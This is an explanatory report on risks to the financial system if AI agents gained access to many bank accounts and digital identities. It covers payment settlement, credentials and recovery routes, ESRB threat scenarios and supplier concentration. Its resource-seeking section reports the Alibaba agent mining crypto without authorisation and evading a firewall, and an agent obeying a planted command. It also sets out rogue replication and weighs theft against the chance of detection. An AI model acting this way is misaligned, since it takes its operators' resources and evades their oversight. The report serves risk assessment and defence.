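# Risks to the financial system if an AI gained access to bank accounts and digital identities at scale

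## How money and identity are held online

What could happen if an AI system gained the use of many bank accounts, digital identities and other online assets is a topic in both financial stability and AI safety. A customer might have given the system access, a criminal or a state might be directing it, or it might be acting on no one's instructions. The possible harms range from theft from individual accounts to interrupted payments and, in the worst case, a general loss of confidence in banks. The International Monetary Fund's article *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warns that extreme losses from cyber incidents could strain banks' funding and raise doubts about their solvency. How much access an AI system could gain depends first on what a bank account is and how a bank decides who may use it.

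### Money as an entry in a ledger

A bank balance is an entry in the bank's ledger recording how much the bank owes the customer. The *Payments Report 2026*, from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, describes money in an account as a claim on the bank. Receiving a salary or paying a bill changes the recorded balances. *Money in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014) gives the example of a debit card purchase, where the banking sector reduces what it owes the shopper and increases what it owes the shop. According to the same paper, bank deposits made up 97% of the British public's money in December 2013, and banknotes and coins made up the rest.

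Banks themselves hold accounts at the central bank. The balances, known as reserves, are an electronic record of what the central bank owes each commercial bank, and banks use them to pay one another. Most transfers between customers of different banks eventually change both the banks' records of customer balances and the central bank's record of reserves.

Deposit insurance protects a depositor's claim on the bank if the bank fails. In Sweden, for example, the state reimburses up to SEK 1,150,000 per person and institution after a bankruptcy. If a thief empties an account at a healthy bank, any refund depends instead on the rules for unauthorised payments.

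### From login to settlement

Suppose a customer in Britain sends £50 to a friend at another bank. She opens her bank's app and authenticates herself, which means showing that she is the known holder of the account, perhaps with a password and a fingerprint. She then enters the friend's account details and the amount. The bank's software checks the balance and any limits on the account, and usually looks for signs of fraud, before it authorises the payment. The remaining steps are clearing and settlement, in the terms of a primer from Payments NZ (2024).

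In clearing, banks exchange messages so that each knows what to do. *How do bank payments work* (2016), by the British bank Monzo, describes this stage of the £50 transfer. The sender's bank keeps a hold on the money while a message travels through VocaLink, the company that ran the messaging for the UK's Faster Payments system. The friend's bank credits the friend's account and sends back an acknowledgement. The sender's bank then releases the hold and debits the £50. If both banks have modern systems, this can all happen in seconds.

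Both customers now see new balances, but no money has moved between the banks. The first bank owes the second £50, and paying that debt is called settlement. Faster Payments uses deferred net settlement, in which banks add up what they owe each other over a period and pay only the difference. For example, if Bank A's customers send £10 million to Bank B and Bank B's customers send £9 million to Bank A, Bank A pays £1 million at the end of the period.

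Other systems settle each payment individually and immediately. In the Riksbank's simplified example of an instant payment, the payer's bank reduces the payer's balance and transfers central bank money to the recipient's bank through RIX, the Swedish settlement system. The recipient's bank increases the recipient's balance only after this transfer. The Federal Reserve's *Unpacking clearing and settlement* explains the trade-off between this approach and netting. Netting reduces the funds that banks need to have ready, but leaves them exposed to each other until they settle. Settling each payment individually removes most of that exposure, but each bank must have enough money available at all times, including nights and weekends.

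Deferred settlement usually gives a victim of theft no extra time to get the money back, because the delay is only between the banks. The Federal Reserve notes that under the rules of faster payment systems, the receiving bank must make final payment to its own customer even if the paying bank never pays. A thief may therefore have emptied the receiving account hours before the banks settle.

The payment network's operator confirms that the routing details are correct and that the receiving bank takes part in the system. It may also confirm that a phone number or account number is linked to a participating bank. These checks do not establish who gave the original instruction. The customer's bank must do that, so if an AI system passes the bank's checks, its payments reach the network in the same form as the customer's own.

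### Types of payment system and the point of no return

Settlement finality is the point after which the system that carried a payment can no longer reverse it. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, defines final settlement as irrevocable and unconditional, and as a legally defined moment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a bank receiving a payment through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, was paid when the Federal Reserve credited its account or sent it the payment order, whichever came first.

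Once a payment is final, the payment system cannot reverse it. A court can still order repayment, and a bank can compensate a customer out of its own funds. The receiving bank can also return the money as a new payment if it is still in the account.

| Type | Speed | Reversibility | Who can stop a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Approval in seconds; the merchant usually receives the money days later | Often reversible for weeks or months, through a dispute with the card issuer | The card issuer, by declining it; the merchant or its bank, before completion |
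| Batch transfer | Same day to a few working days | Returns possible in some cases, within deadlines | The paying bank, before the batch leaves; the receiving bank, by returning it |
| Instant payment | Seconds, at any hour | Generally irrevocable | The paying bank, before sending; the receiving bank, by rejecting the message |
| Large-value system | Immediate once processed, during operating hours | Final once processed | The paying bank or the system's operator, before processing |
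| Cryptocurrency | Seconds to an hour or more, depending on the network | No central operator can reverse a confirmed transfer | An exchange that holds the coins for a customer; for some stablecoins, the issuer |

For cryptocurrencies, in the last row, a network of computers, rather than a company, keeps the ledger, and whoever has the right cryptographic key can move the coins. Stablecoins are tokens that an issuer promises to keep at the value of an ordinary currency. The issuer can sometimes freeze a holding, but the Riksbank points out that the state's deposit guarantee does not cover stablecoins.

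US payment networks differ widely in the sums they move. ACH, the main batch network, carried 35.2 billion payments worth $93 trillion in 2025, or about $2,600 each, according to Independent Banker's *ACH Network sees volume and value increases in 2025, Q4* (2026). The average Fedwire transfer that year was $5.3 million, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Turn $5.3 Million Wires Into Strategic Assets*. A Federal Reserve release on Business Wire in July 2025 put Fedwire's daily total at more than $4.7 trillion. That is roughly 1,500 times the daily value settled by FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, which averaged about $3.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *FedNow* (2026).

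FedNow is growing quickly. According to the Federal Reserve's *FedNow® Service Volume and Value Statistics*, it settled 1.5 million payments in all of 2024 and 5.0 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Its maximum payment rose from $1 million to $10 million on 12 November 2025, as the Federal Reserve's *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025) announced, although each bank may set a lower limit. Payments that once went through slower or more specialised systems can now become irrevocable within seconds, even on a Sunday night. This change matters more for assessing risk than FedNow's present size, because a single mistaken or fraudulent instruction can now move more money, with no more time to catch it.

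### Credentials, access tokens and digital identities

A bank's ledger is only as safe as the bank's method of deciding who may change it, and that method relies on credentials. A credential is anything that proves to a system who is making a request, such as a password or a cryptographic key. The digital identity of a person or firm is the wider set of records and credentials by which online services recognise them. For a person, this includes the name and date of birth in a bank's files, a phone number and the login for an e-mail account.

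A bank checks identity at two points. When someone applies for an account, the bank carries out identity proofing, which means checking that the applicant is a real person and is who they claim to be. At each later login it carries out authentication, which only links the visitor to an existing account. If authentication is weak, someone with no right to a genuine customer's account can use it, a crime known as account takeover. Weak proofing lets criminals open accounts under false names, including mule accounts, which receive stolen money and pass it on.

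An access token is a credential that one service issues to another. For example, a customer who wants a budgeting app to read her transactions can log in at her bank and approve the request. The bank then gives the app a token, which the app presents each time it asks for data, without needing her password. The bank can attach conditions such as an expiry date or read-only access, which lets the app see the account's data but not move money. Either the customer or the bank can later cancel the token without affecting other logins. This form of delegated access is much safer than sharing a password, but many tokens work for whoever holds them. A company that stores such tokens for a million customers therefore has access to all of those customers' accounts, within the limits of each token's permissions.

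People lose their passwords, so services need a way to let them back in, and most rely on an e-mail address or a phone number. *Personal Information Leakage During Password Recovery of Internet Services* (2016) reports that Facebook at that time let users reset a password through an e-mail address, a Google account or a mobile number. Anyone who controls the inbox can receive the reset message and set a new password without knowing the old one. Many of a person's accounts may use the same inbox for recovery, so losing control of it can expose all of them.

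*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) turns this into a calculation. Its method draws each account as a graph of the routes that lead into it. If a route demands several checks, an intruder must pass all of them, so the route scores as high as its strongest check. If an account has several routes, the intruder needs only the easiest, so the account scores as low as its weakest route:

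*security of account = minimum over all routes of (maximum strength among the checks on that route)*

On an illustrative scale from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong), a login that requires both a password scoring 1 and a physical security key scoring 3 has a score of 3. If the account can also be reset through an e-mail address that scores 1, the whole account scores 1, because an intruder can use the reset to bypass the key. The study could not examine every recovery e-mail account, so it assumed the worst case and gave them all a low score. Those scores are therefore little guide to how secure people's inboxes really are.

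Personal information also links accounts. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) maps how details inside one compromised account, such as an identity number or a bank card number, can serve as credentials at another. An assessment that considers each account separately will miss these links. Banks commonly ask for more than an e-mail link before they restore access, so the example of a social network does not apply directly to them. But a financial risk assessment should still include e-mail and phone accounts, even though they hold no money.

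### Three levels of access

"Access to the banking system" can mean at least three things, which differ in what an intruder or a malfunctioning AI system could do.

Someone who controls a customer's account can give only the instructions that the customer could give. They can use only the money and credit available to that customer, within any limits the bank applies. Causing large losses through customer accounts therefore requires control of many accounts, or of a few that belong to large firms.

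An intruder in a bank's internal systems might alter the ledger, approve payments on behalf of many customers, or lock staff out. A false ledger entry can increase what the bank appears to owe someone, but it cannot create reserves, because the central bank keeps the record of those. The main danger is that somebody can spend the false balance before the bank notices. When the holder sends it to another bank, the first bank has to pay with real reserves, and it can run short.

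The third level is infrastructure that many banks share. It includes financial market infrastructures (shared systems through which institutions pay, clear or settle) and the outside firms that supply banks with software, cloud computing or identity checks. Access at this level can cause harm without theft, because if a shared system stops working or banks no longer trust its records, payments can halt at institutions that no one has attacked. The IMF places its main emphasis on this risk of "correlated failures" across institutions that depend on the same technology.

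An intruder can sometimes move from one level of access to another, but assessors should not assume this without evidence. For example, ten thousand stolen customer passwords do not by themselves give anyone control of a bank's ledger.

### AI agents and the meaning of "at scale"

An AI agent is an AI system that can produce text and also take actions through software, such as logging in or sending a payment. If a user tells it to pay the phone bill, the underlying model turns the request into commands for the bank's software and uses each result to choose the next step. Ordinary programs have made automatic payments for decades, but someone had to specify each step in advance. An agent can work from a vague instruction and handle pages or replies that its developers never anticipated, which makes it more useful but harder to predict. To act on an account, it still needs a credential or a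 token, or a security flaw that lets it bypass them.

AI agents can gain access at scale because operators can run many copies of an agent at the same time. Three quantities define that scale: the number of accounts within reach, the value that someone could move from them, and how fast the agents act compared with how fast others can respond.

An intruder with access to a few large accounts may be able to take as much money as one with access to many small ones. In an invented example, an intruder could take £500 million either by taking £500 from each of a million accounts or by taking £2.5 million from each of 200 company accounts. The first case would overwhelm a bank's call centre and affect a million households. The second might go unnoticed by the public but could leave the bank short of funds by the afternoon. On FedNow, about 300 payments at the $10 million maximum would equal the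 total value the service settled on an average day in the second quarter of 2026.

Speed determines how much of the value within reach someone can move. If one person needed three minutes for each of the million accounts, the work would take almost six years without a break. A thousand copies of an agent, working at the same pace, would finish in 50 hours. These figures are invented too, and they assume that nobody intervenes, which is unlikely over two days. They should be compared with the time a bank needs to notice the pattern and block the payments. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap, describing attack and defence at machine speed that outpace human response. Banks' automated defences also run at machine speed, so a fast agent does not always succeed. Access is "at scale" when the accounts are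 too many, or too large, for a bank to handle case by case, and the money can leave before the bank's defences, human or automated, can stop it.

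## Deciding which scenarios to assess

The danger from an AI system with access to a million accounts depends on who is using it and why. A gang that wants money has to get it out of the banking system, whereas a government that wants information may leave every balance untouched. A risk assessment therefore needs a few concrete scenarios before it can estimate the danger. Each scenario specifies who directs the AI, what they want, and what level of access they have.

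### Building a scenario from three choices

Scenarios differ in whom the AI acts for (a customer, a criminal, a state or no one), the aim (money, information or disruption) and the level of access (customer accounts, a bank's internal systems or shared infrastructure). This gives 36 combinations, which is too many to assess one by one. An assessor can drop the implausible ones, such as a customer's shopping agent that reaches a settlement system, and merge those that are subject to the same safeguards and would cause similar losses.

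The same type of actor can direct an AI for different purposes. North Korea steals for revenue, though states are often associated with spying and sabotage. According to blockchain data cited in the Atlantic Council opinion piece *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, hackers linked to North Korea stole more than $2 billion in crypto assets in 2025, including about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. To a bank, a state that wants money looks much like a well-funded criminal group, so the two can share a scenario. The piece also describes a March 2025 attack that fed corrupted data to trading models at several Western institutions. An assessor should not build a scenario on that attack, because the piece names no source and calls the details confidential.

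A scenario can also start with a customer in control of the agent and end with a criminal in control, because control can change partway through a task. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions AIxbt, an agent that held cryptocurrency and sent about $100,000 of it to an attacker who had secretly given the agent a command. AIxbt had legitimate access throughout.

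An AI agent could cause harm that no one intended in two ways. The simpler is by making a mistake in an assigned task. Marino and Juels report that an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. The other is by pursuing something nobody asked for, which is a form of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. Mistakes like Lobstar Wilde's need no special theory to explain them, but the idea that an AI would seek money on its own does, and it is much more disputed.

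### The European Systemic Risk Board's scenarios

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. Its paper *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026) presents three scenarios involving frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. The scenarios are in order of severity. They are illustrations, and the ESRB does not estimate how likely any of them is.

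In the mildest scenario, organised criminals and profit-seeking state-linked groups attack smaller banks, other financial firms and crypto companies. They steal assets, start large transfers and use ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. Most banks lose little, though the authorities have to resolve one failing bank. Several crypto firms suffer catastrophic damage, and some go bankrupt. Customers then move deposits from smaller banks to larger ones, and rating agencies downgrade the smaller banks, which causes more money to leave.

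In the espionage scenario, intelligence services of highly capable states target large EU banks, central banks and other financial authorities. Within three months they have secret access to most of them. The banks notice anomalies in their systems but mostly dismiss them as noise, and customers notice nothing. The damage comes later, when foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business from European banks.

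The most severe scenario is an attack on payment, clearing and settlement systems. In this scenario, a state obtains a frontier model, and European intelligence wrongly concludes that its main targets will be military sites and utilities. When the state can no longer hide its use of the model, it attacks early, using whatever access to systems it has gained. It also spreads false information to frighten the public and leaks the model to criminals and activists, who join the attack. Backup arrangements cannot handle so many simultaneous failures, and the financial system suffers severe short-term and long-term damage.

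In the ESRB's ranking, the mildest scenario is the only one built around theft, and the most severe involves no theft by the state. An assessor who ranks scenarios by how much money an attacker could take would therefore put them in the wrong order.

In all three scenarios, human attackers also choose the targets and use AI as a tool. The ESRB says in a footnote that a "fully automated" attack does not mean the whole attack chain is autonomous, only that AI agents can carry it out without human intervention as part of a pipeline. All three scenarios start with someone breaking into an institution. An assessor who uses only the ESRB's list would therefore leave out scenarios that begin with access customers have willingly given to an agent, and scenarios in which an AI acts on its own.

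### Why an AI might seek money without being told to

The usual argument for including an AI that acts on its own comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, or "drives", including a drive to acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

A system with a goal chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power or money, so getting them becomes an intermediate goal. If nothing in the system's objective counts against theft, theft is another way to get them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It needs computing power to run its software and could use money for books and tutors, so he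 concludes that the goal would motivate "breaking into computers and robbing banks".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on Omohundro's paper in his book on superintelligence. The paper's idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones is now usually called instrumental convergence. It extends to accounts and identities because an AI that needs money also needs somewhere to keep it. To open an ordinary bank account, the AI would have to pass as a person or a firm, or find someone willing to act for it.

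Money matters most in a threat model called rogue replication. In this scenario, an AI escapes its operators' control with a copy of its own software, earns or steals money, and rents computers to run more copies, which bring in more money. Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency is a step towards self-replication because it can buy computing power. They note that tests for self-replication already check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

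As a hypothetical example, if renting the computers to run one copy of an agent cost $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year, an income of $1 million a year would keep five copies running. A theft as large as the Bybit one would pay for about 8,500 copies for a year, if the AI could spend the money. So a rogue AI could support itself on an income far too small to disrupt the banking system. Only a much larger expansion would require thefts big enough to matter for financial stability, or a great deal of legitimate business.

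### Why cryptocurrency suits an agent that no one controls

Marino and Juels start from the observation that many cryptocurrencies have no central operator. They describe three kinds of harm that they believe do not arise when agents use ordinary money.

They call the first of these *autonomy*, meaning that nobody can easily stop what an agent does on a blockchain (the ledger behind a cryptocurrency) because there is no operator to appeal to. The agent can also publish a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. A fraudulent contract could keep collecting money from victims after the agent that created it is no longer running.

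*Anonymity* arises because blockchain addresses are not tied to names. Investigators may be unable to tell which agent made a transaction, or even whether it was an agent or a person. Marino and Juels suggest that a rogue AI could raise money through routine crypto trading, which would be hard to distinguish from other people's trades.

*Automaticity* affects how the agent deals with other people. A smart contract pays automatically once its conditions are met, so a supplier doesn't have to trust the buyer or even know that it is an AI. An agent could use such contracts to hire criminals or to buy computing power from an honest firm.

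How much these advantages help an agent depends on where it wants to spend the money. Exchanges that turn crypto into ordinary currency often have to identify their customers, and blockchains keep a public record of every transfer, which can help investigators. Marino and Juels acknowledge these limits but reply that criminals already get around them with lax exchanges and with services that obscure where coins came from. The exchanges matter most for a bank's risk assessment, because an agent that earns and spends entirely in crypto barely touches the banking system, while one that wants to move large sums between the two has to get past someone who can refuse the transfer.

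### The Alibaba incident

In March 2026, several news outlets reported what looked like a real case of an AI seeking money. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described an agent called ROME, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the episode to long-standing warnings about convergent instrumental goals.

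*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical paper, describes the incident in a short passage. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations to earn new coins. The team first suspected a misconfigured system or an outside intruder. When the violations kept recurring, the team compared their times with its records and found that they occurred while an agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself.

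According to the paper, the agent diverted graphics processors to mining and connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. Neither action was part of its assigned tasks or needed to complete them.

If the account is right, an AI agent can develop money-making behaviour that nobody requested, using resources its operators gave it for something else. This gives some support to the first half of the resource argument. The incident provides much less evidence about bank accounts, because the agent took computing time from its own operators, and the paper's description mentions no theft from a customer and no use of a false identity. The description also doesn't include the amount mined, a wallet or extracts from the logs, so readers cannot judge whether the agent earned anything.

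The agent's reasons are also unclear. The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful actions. The phrase could mean that the agent mined coins as a means to an end, or only that mining was a by-product of training. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the agent was pursuing a higher reward, but also that the trigger for the mining is unknown and that the training data may have included material about mining. The paper's account of the incident includes no experiment to distinguish these explanations.

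The paper also leaves it unclear which model was responsible. The passage places the events at the stage when the team was collecting example runs for training, and the paper says the team used several language models for that work. A few sentences later, it attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning. The headlines about ROME may therefore name the wrong system. I would treat the incident as a reason to keep the uncontrolled AI on the list of scenarios, but not as evidence that AI systems generally seek money.

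### Objections to the resource argument

Much of the disagreement is about whether real AI systems resemble Omohundro's chess robot. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, summarises his claim as "for goal-seeking systems, the goals always justify the means". The chess robot behaves this way because it has one goal and nothing to weigh against it. Developers train today's agents to follow many rules at once, including rules against theft. Omohundro's own claim also applies only where nobody has counteracted the drive. His defenders can reply that training is imperfect, and that an agent may follow a rule in tests but break it in unfamiliar circumstances. The disagreement is then about how reliable the training is, which has to be settled by experiments rather than theory.

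Another objection is that large thefts attract attention. If an AI emptied thousands of accounts, banks would freeze payments and investigators would look for the computers involved. An agent that needed to keep running would have good reason to avoid this. Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose that an agent has a 60% chance of reaching its goal if it sticks to lawful income. With stolen money the chance rises to 90%, but if anyone detects the theft, the agent is shut down and fails. Theft is then the better choice only if

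*0.9 × (chance of escaping detection) > 0.6*

which means that the chance of escaping has to be above two-thirds. Better detection therefore makes theft less attractive to a capable agent, as well as limiting the damage. But the calculation protects nobody from an agent that misjudges its chances, and it matters less if the agent can finish its task before anyone responds.

The Bybit theft shows that thieves can take a very large sum even when the crime soon becomes public. But those thieves were linked to a state, which can shelter its hackers from arrest and give them time to launder the money. An AI acting alone would have to find that help itself.

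Earning money lawfully may also be easier than stealing it. Omohundro lists trade alongside theft as a way to get resources, and Marino and Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths that promoted a crypto token in its wallet until the holding was worth more than $1 million. If agents can earn money by trading or selling services, a resource-seeking AI might never attack a bank. It could still need accounts to receive payment, and might open them under false names or pay people to lend their accounts. Banks would then be more vulnerable through their identity checks on new accounts than through their fraud checks on payments.

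Finally, people decide how much access an agent gets, so an agent that misused small sums would probably lose its access before anyone trusted it with large ones. This depends on someone noticing the misuse and understanding it. In the Alibaba case, the firewall caught the behaviour but the team's training measurements had not, and the team at first took it for an ordinary security problem.

Together, these objections make a large, unprompted bank theft by an AI the least well-supported scenario considered here. It is still worth assessing because some of the usual deterrents would fail, since an AI cannot be imprisoned and may have no owner to sue. Including it adds little work because most of the safeguards that would stop it also stop criminals.

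### Disruption without usable money

After moving money out of a victim's account, a thief still has to turn it into something spendable, usually by passing it through mule accounts and then withdrawing cash or buying crypto. Each step gives banks another chance to freeze the money, and many fraud controls focus on these steps.

An attacker who only wants disruption doesn't need to steal any money. In a hypothetical example, an AI with access to 100,000 accounts at one bank sends £300 from each to another of those accounts, chosen at random. The bank's total deposits do not change and no criminal gains money. But the bank now has £30 million in disputed payments, and tens of thousands of customers have money that isn't theirs, some of which they will spend. Checks for known mule accounts would find nothing, because every recipient is a genuine customer. Checks for unusual payments to new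 recipients might catch the transfers.

An attacker with deeper access could do more harm without making any payments, by corrupting a bank's records or stopping a shared system. The attacker may still profit indirectly. For example, the Atlantic Council describes a hypothetical ransomware attack on regional banks, timed to coincide with bets that their share prices will fall.

Useful measures of a disruptive attack are how many people lose access to their money, for how long, and how quickly the bank can establish the correct balances. The amount stolen is a poor measure. Whether customers rush to withdraw their deposits after an attack is a separate question that depends on how bank runs develop.

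### Five scenarios to carry forward

The table includes the ESRB's three scenarios and the two missing from its list. The criminal scenario is broader than the ESRB's version because it also covers thefts through customer accounts. The last column describes the evidence for each scenario as a whole, so a single mistaken payment or crypto theft is only partial support for a scenario involving thousands of bank accounts.

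| Scenario | Who directs the AI | What is sought | Access | Harm to estimate | Present support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' agents fail together | Customers, until an error or a planted command takes over | Ordinary tasks, such as paying bills; money, if a criminal takes over | Customer accounts, through delegated access | Many wrong payments before anyone can switch the agents off | Single cases involving crypto, reported by Marino and Juels |
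| Mass theft | Criminals, or a state that wants revenue | Money | Many customer accounts, or the internal systems of smaller institutions | Stolen funds, refunds, and deposits moving to larger banks | Large crypto thefts by people, such as Bybit; ESRB scenario |
| Hidden espionage | A highly capable state | Information | Internal systems of large banks and authorities | Lost secrets, and footholds that could later serve for disruption | Hypothetical ESRB scenario |
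| Coordinated disruption | A state, perhaps joined by criminals and activists | Disruption | Shared payment, clearing and settlement systems | Halted payments and loss of confidence, including at banks not attacked | Hypothetical ESRB scenario |
| Uncontrolled AI seeks resources | No one | Money, computing power and accounts | Crypto wallets, and bank accounts opened under false names or taken over | Fraud losses that are hard to trace; large thefts in the extreme case | Omohundro's argument, and the disputed Alibaba incident |

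## Finding the shared services that reach many accounts

Mass theft and coordinated disruption both become easier if many banks depend on the same outside firm. If 50 banks use the same company to keep their ledgers or check their customers' identities, an intruder may be able to reach all of them by breaking into that company instead of each bank separately. An assessor can look for such companies without knowing how capable an attacker's AI is, because the work is mostly tracing who supplies what to whom.

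### Drawing the map

To map the shared services, the assessor starts with one ordinary account and lists every service it needs, from account opening through logins and payments to password recovery. The assessor then identifies the third-party provider behind each service, and that provider's own suppliers. Finally, the assessor counts how many accounts depend on each supplier and notes what someone in control of that supplier could do to them.

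In an invented example, four banks hold 10 million accounts. Bank A has 5 million, Bank B has 3 million, and Banks C and D have 1 million each. Banks A and B run their own ledgers, while C and D rent theirs from Processor X. Cloud Y hosts Bank A's and Processor X's systems, and Cloud Z hosts Bank B's. Banks A, B and C use the same identity checker.

| Supplier | Banks with a contract | Accounts at those banks | Accounts including indirect links | What an intruder might do |
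|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor X | C, D | 2 million | 2 million | Change balances, or stop both banks |
| Cloud Y | A | 5 million | 7 million | Stop services; read data that the banks have not encrypted |
| Cloud Z | B | 3 million | 3 million | The same, for Bank B |
| Identity checker | A, B, C | 9 million | 9 million | Steal identity documents, or approve false applicants |

If Cloud Y stops, Processor X stops too, and so do Banks C and D. Neither bank has a contract with Cloud Y, and their managers may not know that the banks depend on it.

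The danger a supplier poses depends on what an intruder could do there as well as on how many accounts it reaches. In the example, the identity checker reaches the most accounts, but an intruder there could not directly move anyone's money. Processor X reaches far fewer accounts, but an intruder there could do more to each of them. The ranking therefore depends on the scenario. An assessor worried about theft would look at Processor X first, and one worried about disruption would start with Cloud Y.

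### Where dependence concentrates

Core banking processors run the software that keeps a bank's ledger. Many small banks rent this software because they cannot afford to build it. Fiserv, a large American processor, says it supplies cybersecurity to thousands of financial institutions, including community banks and credit unions. An intruder with access to a processor could reach the internal systems of many banks at once, but only if the intruder can cross the barriers that separate one client's records from another's. An assessor should ask the processor how it tests those barriers.

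Cloud providers rent out computers and storage. The main risk they pose is disruption, because a bank can protect its data by encrypting it with keys the provider doesn't hold, but it can't run its software if the provider's machines stop.

Other shared services control logins. Bank employees often reach their internal tools through single sign-on, which lets one login open many systems. An intruder who controlled the company that runs the login service might be able to pose as staff at many of its clients. Some countries have a similar service for the public. Most adults in Sweden log in to their bank and to government services with BankID, an electronic identity issued by banks. Each customer's key is stored on their own phone, so stealing one key exposes one person, though perhaps at every bank they use, but a fault in the central service could affect nearly everyone.

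Open-banking data aggregators collect account data from many banks and pass it to budgeting apps, lenders and other services that customers have approved. To do this, they hold large stores of access tokens. To judge the danger, the assessor needs separate counts of live read-only tokens and live tokens that can start payments, because a count of customers does not distinguish between them.

Swift, the best-known payment messaging network, connects more than 11,000 institutions. An intruder who takes over one bank's connection can send messages only as that bank, but a failure of the network itself would affect all its members.

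Banks also share open-source software, which anyone may use and adapt, and which has no supplier in the usual sense. The same component can be inside thousands of products. When a serious flaw was found in 2021 in Log4j, a free tool for recording what a program does, companies around the world had to search their systems for copies of the tool. The ESRB warns that volunteer and other open-source projects may be unable to issue fixes as fast as AI models find flaws. Commercial software creates the same kind of exposure. In 2026, New York's financial regulator warned banks about a flaw in a piece of IT software and later acknowledged that the flaw had affected some of the firms it oversees (Pape, 2026, *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms*).

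AI providers are the newest layer, and the other layers often depend on them. Fiserv announced in 2026 that it was developing AI agents with OpenAI for its banking platform. A community bank that uses the platform could come to depend on OpenAI without ever signing a contract with it.

Banks can also lose an AI service without any attack or technical fault. According to the ESRB, by July 2026 Anthropic had suspended all customers' access to its most capable cyber models, citing US export controls. Some institutions had been using those models to find weaknesses in their own systems. A provider can also change a model while banks are relying on it. In the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of the AI Consortium, which has co-chairs from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said that suppliers often make changes at short notice and that firms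 have little control over them. They also said that failures can be correlated even when firms use different models, for instance because the models depend on the same services.

### What the market shares measure

The best official figures on AI suppliers in Britain come from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those that mattered most to their business. Many firms said their cloud providers were critical and hard to replace. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives earlier figures.

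| Survey | Top three cloud providers | AI models | What the percentages count |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2024 | 73% | Top three: 44% | Providers that firms named |
| UK, 2026 | 79% | Top three: 54% | Relationships between firms and providers |
| Global, 2026 | More than 80% | OpenAI 76%, Google 57%, Anthropic 35% | Firms that use the provider |

The rise between the two British surveys is only a rough guide to the trend. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. Of the 196 firms that replied in 2026, only 105 completed the full survey, which is the basis for most of the detailed findings. The results describe those firms rather than the whole sector.

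A provider's share of relationships is also easy to mistake for the share of firms that use it. Suppose ten firms each use the same large cloud provider and a different small one. The large provider has 10 of the 20 relationships, or 50%, but all ten firms depend on it. The British figures could therefore understate how many firms a failure would reach. They could also overstate the harm, because they count a firm that uses a model to summarise meetings the same as one that uses it to screen payments.

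The global figures, from Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), count firms instead. The shares of firms using OpenAI, Google and Anthropic add up to 168%, so many firms use more than one. This helps if one model can take over when another fails, but if each model does a different job, the firm has more suppliers whose failure could disrupt it. The same survey found that 48% of the regulators who responded used OpenAI, so a serious failure there could also hamper some of the authorities trying to manage it.

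These surveys identify the suppliers worth investigating, but none of them counts bank accounts or records which credentials an AI system holds. The assessor still has to find out what each supplier can do.

### When one supplier's failure reached many firms

The largest recent example was an accident, not an attack. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that watches for intruders on its clients' computers. The software runs in the innermost part of Windows, so when it failed to handle the update, the whole machine crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks, among others. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, because a computer that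 crashes each time it starts cannot easily download a fix.

The outage shows that market share can understate how much disruption a supplier can cause. It affected less than 1% of machines but caused disruption worldwide because large organisations used those machines for important work. Suppliers of security software also belong on the map because their products have deep access to clients' systems and update themselves quickly. A malicious update could spread the same way as a faulty one.

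In November 2023, ransomware struck Ongoing Operations, a cloud provider for much smaller institutions, American credit unions (banks that their members own). Nearly 60 credit unions had outages, according to SC Magazine's *60 credit unions knocked offline temporarily by third-party ransomware attack*. The attack also affected FedComp, a company that processes data for credit unions, which makes it a real example of the indirect link in the invented map. Ongoing Operations reported no evidence that data had been misused, and the harm came from the interruption.

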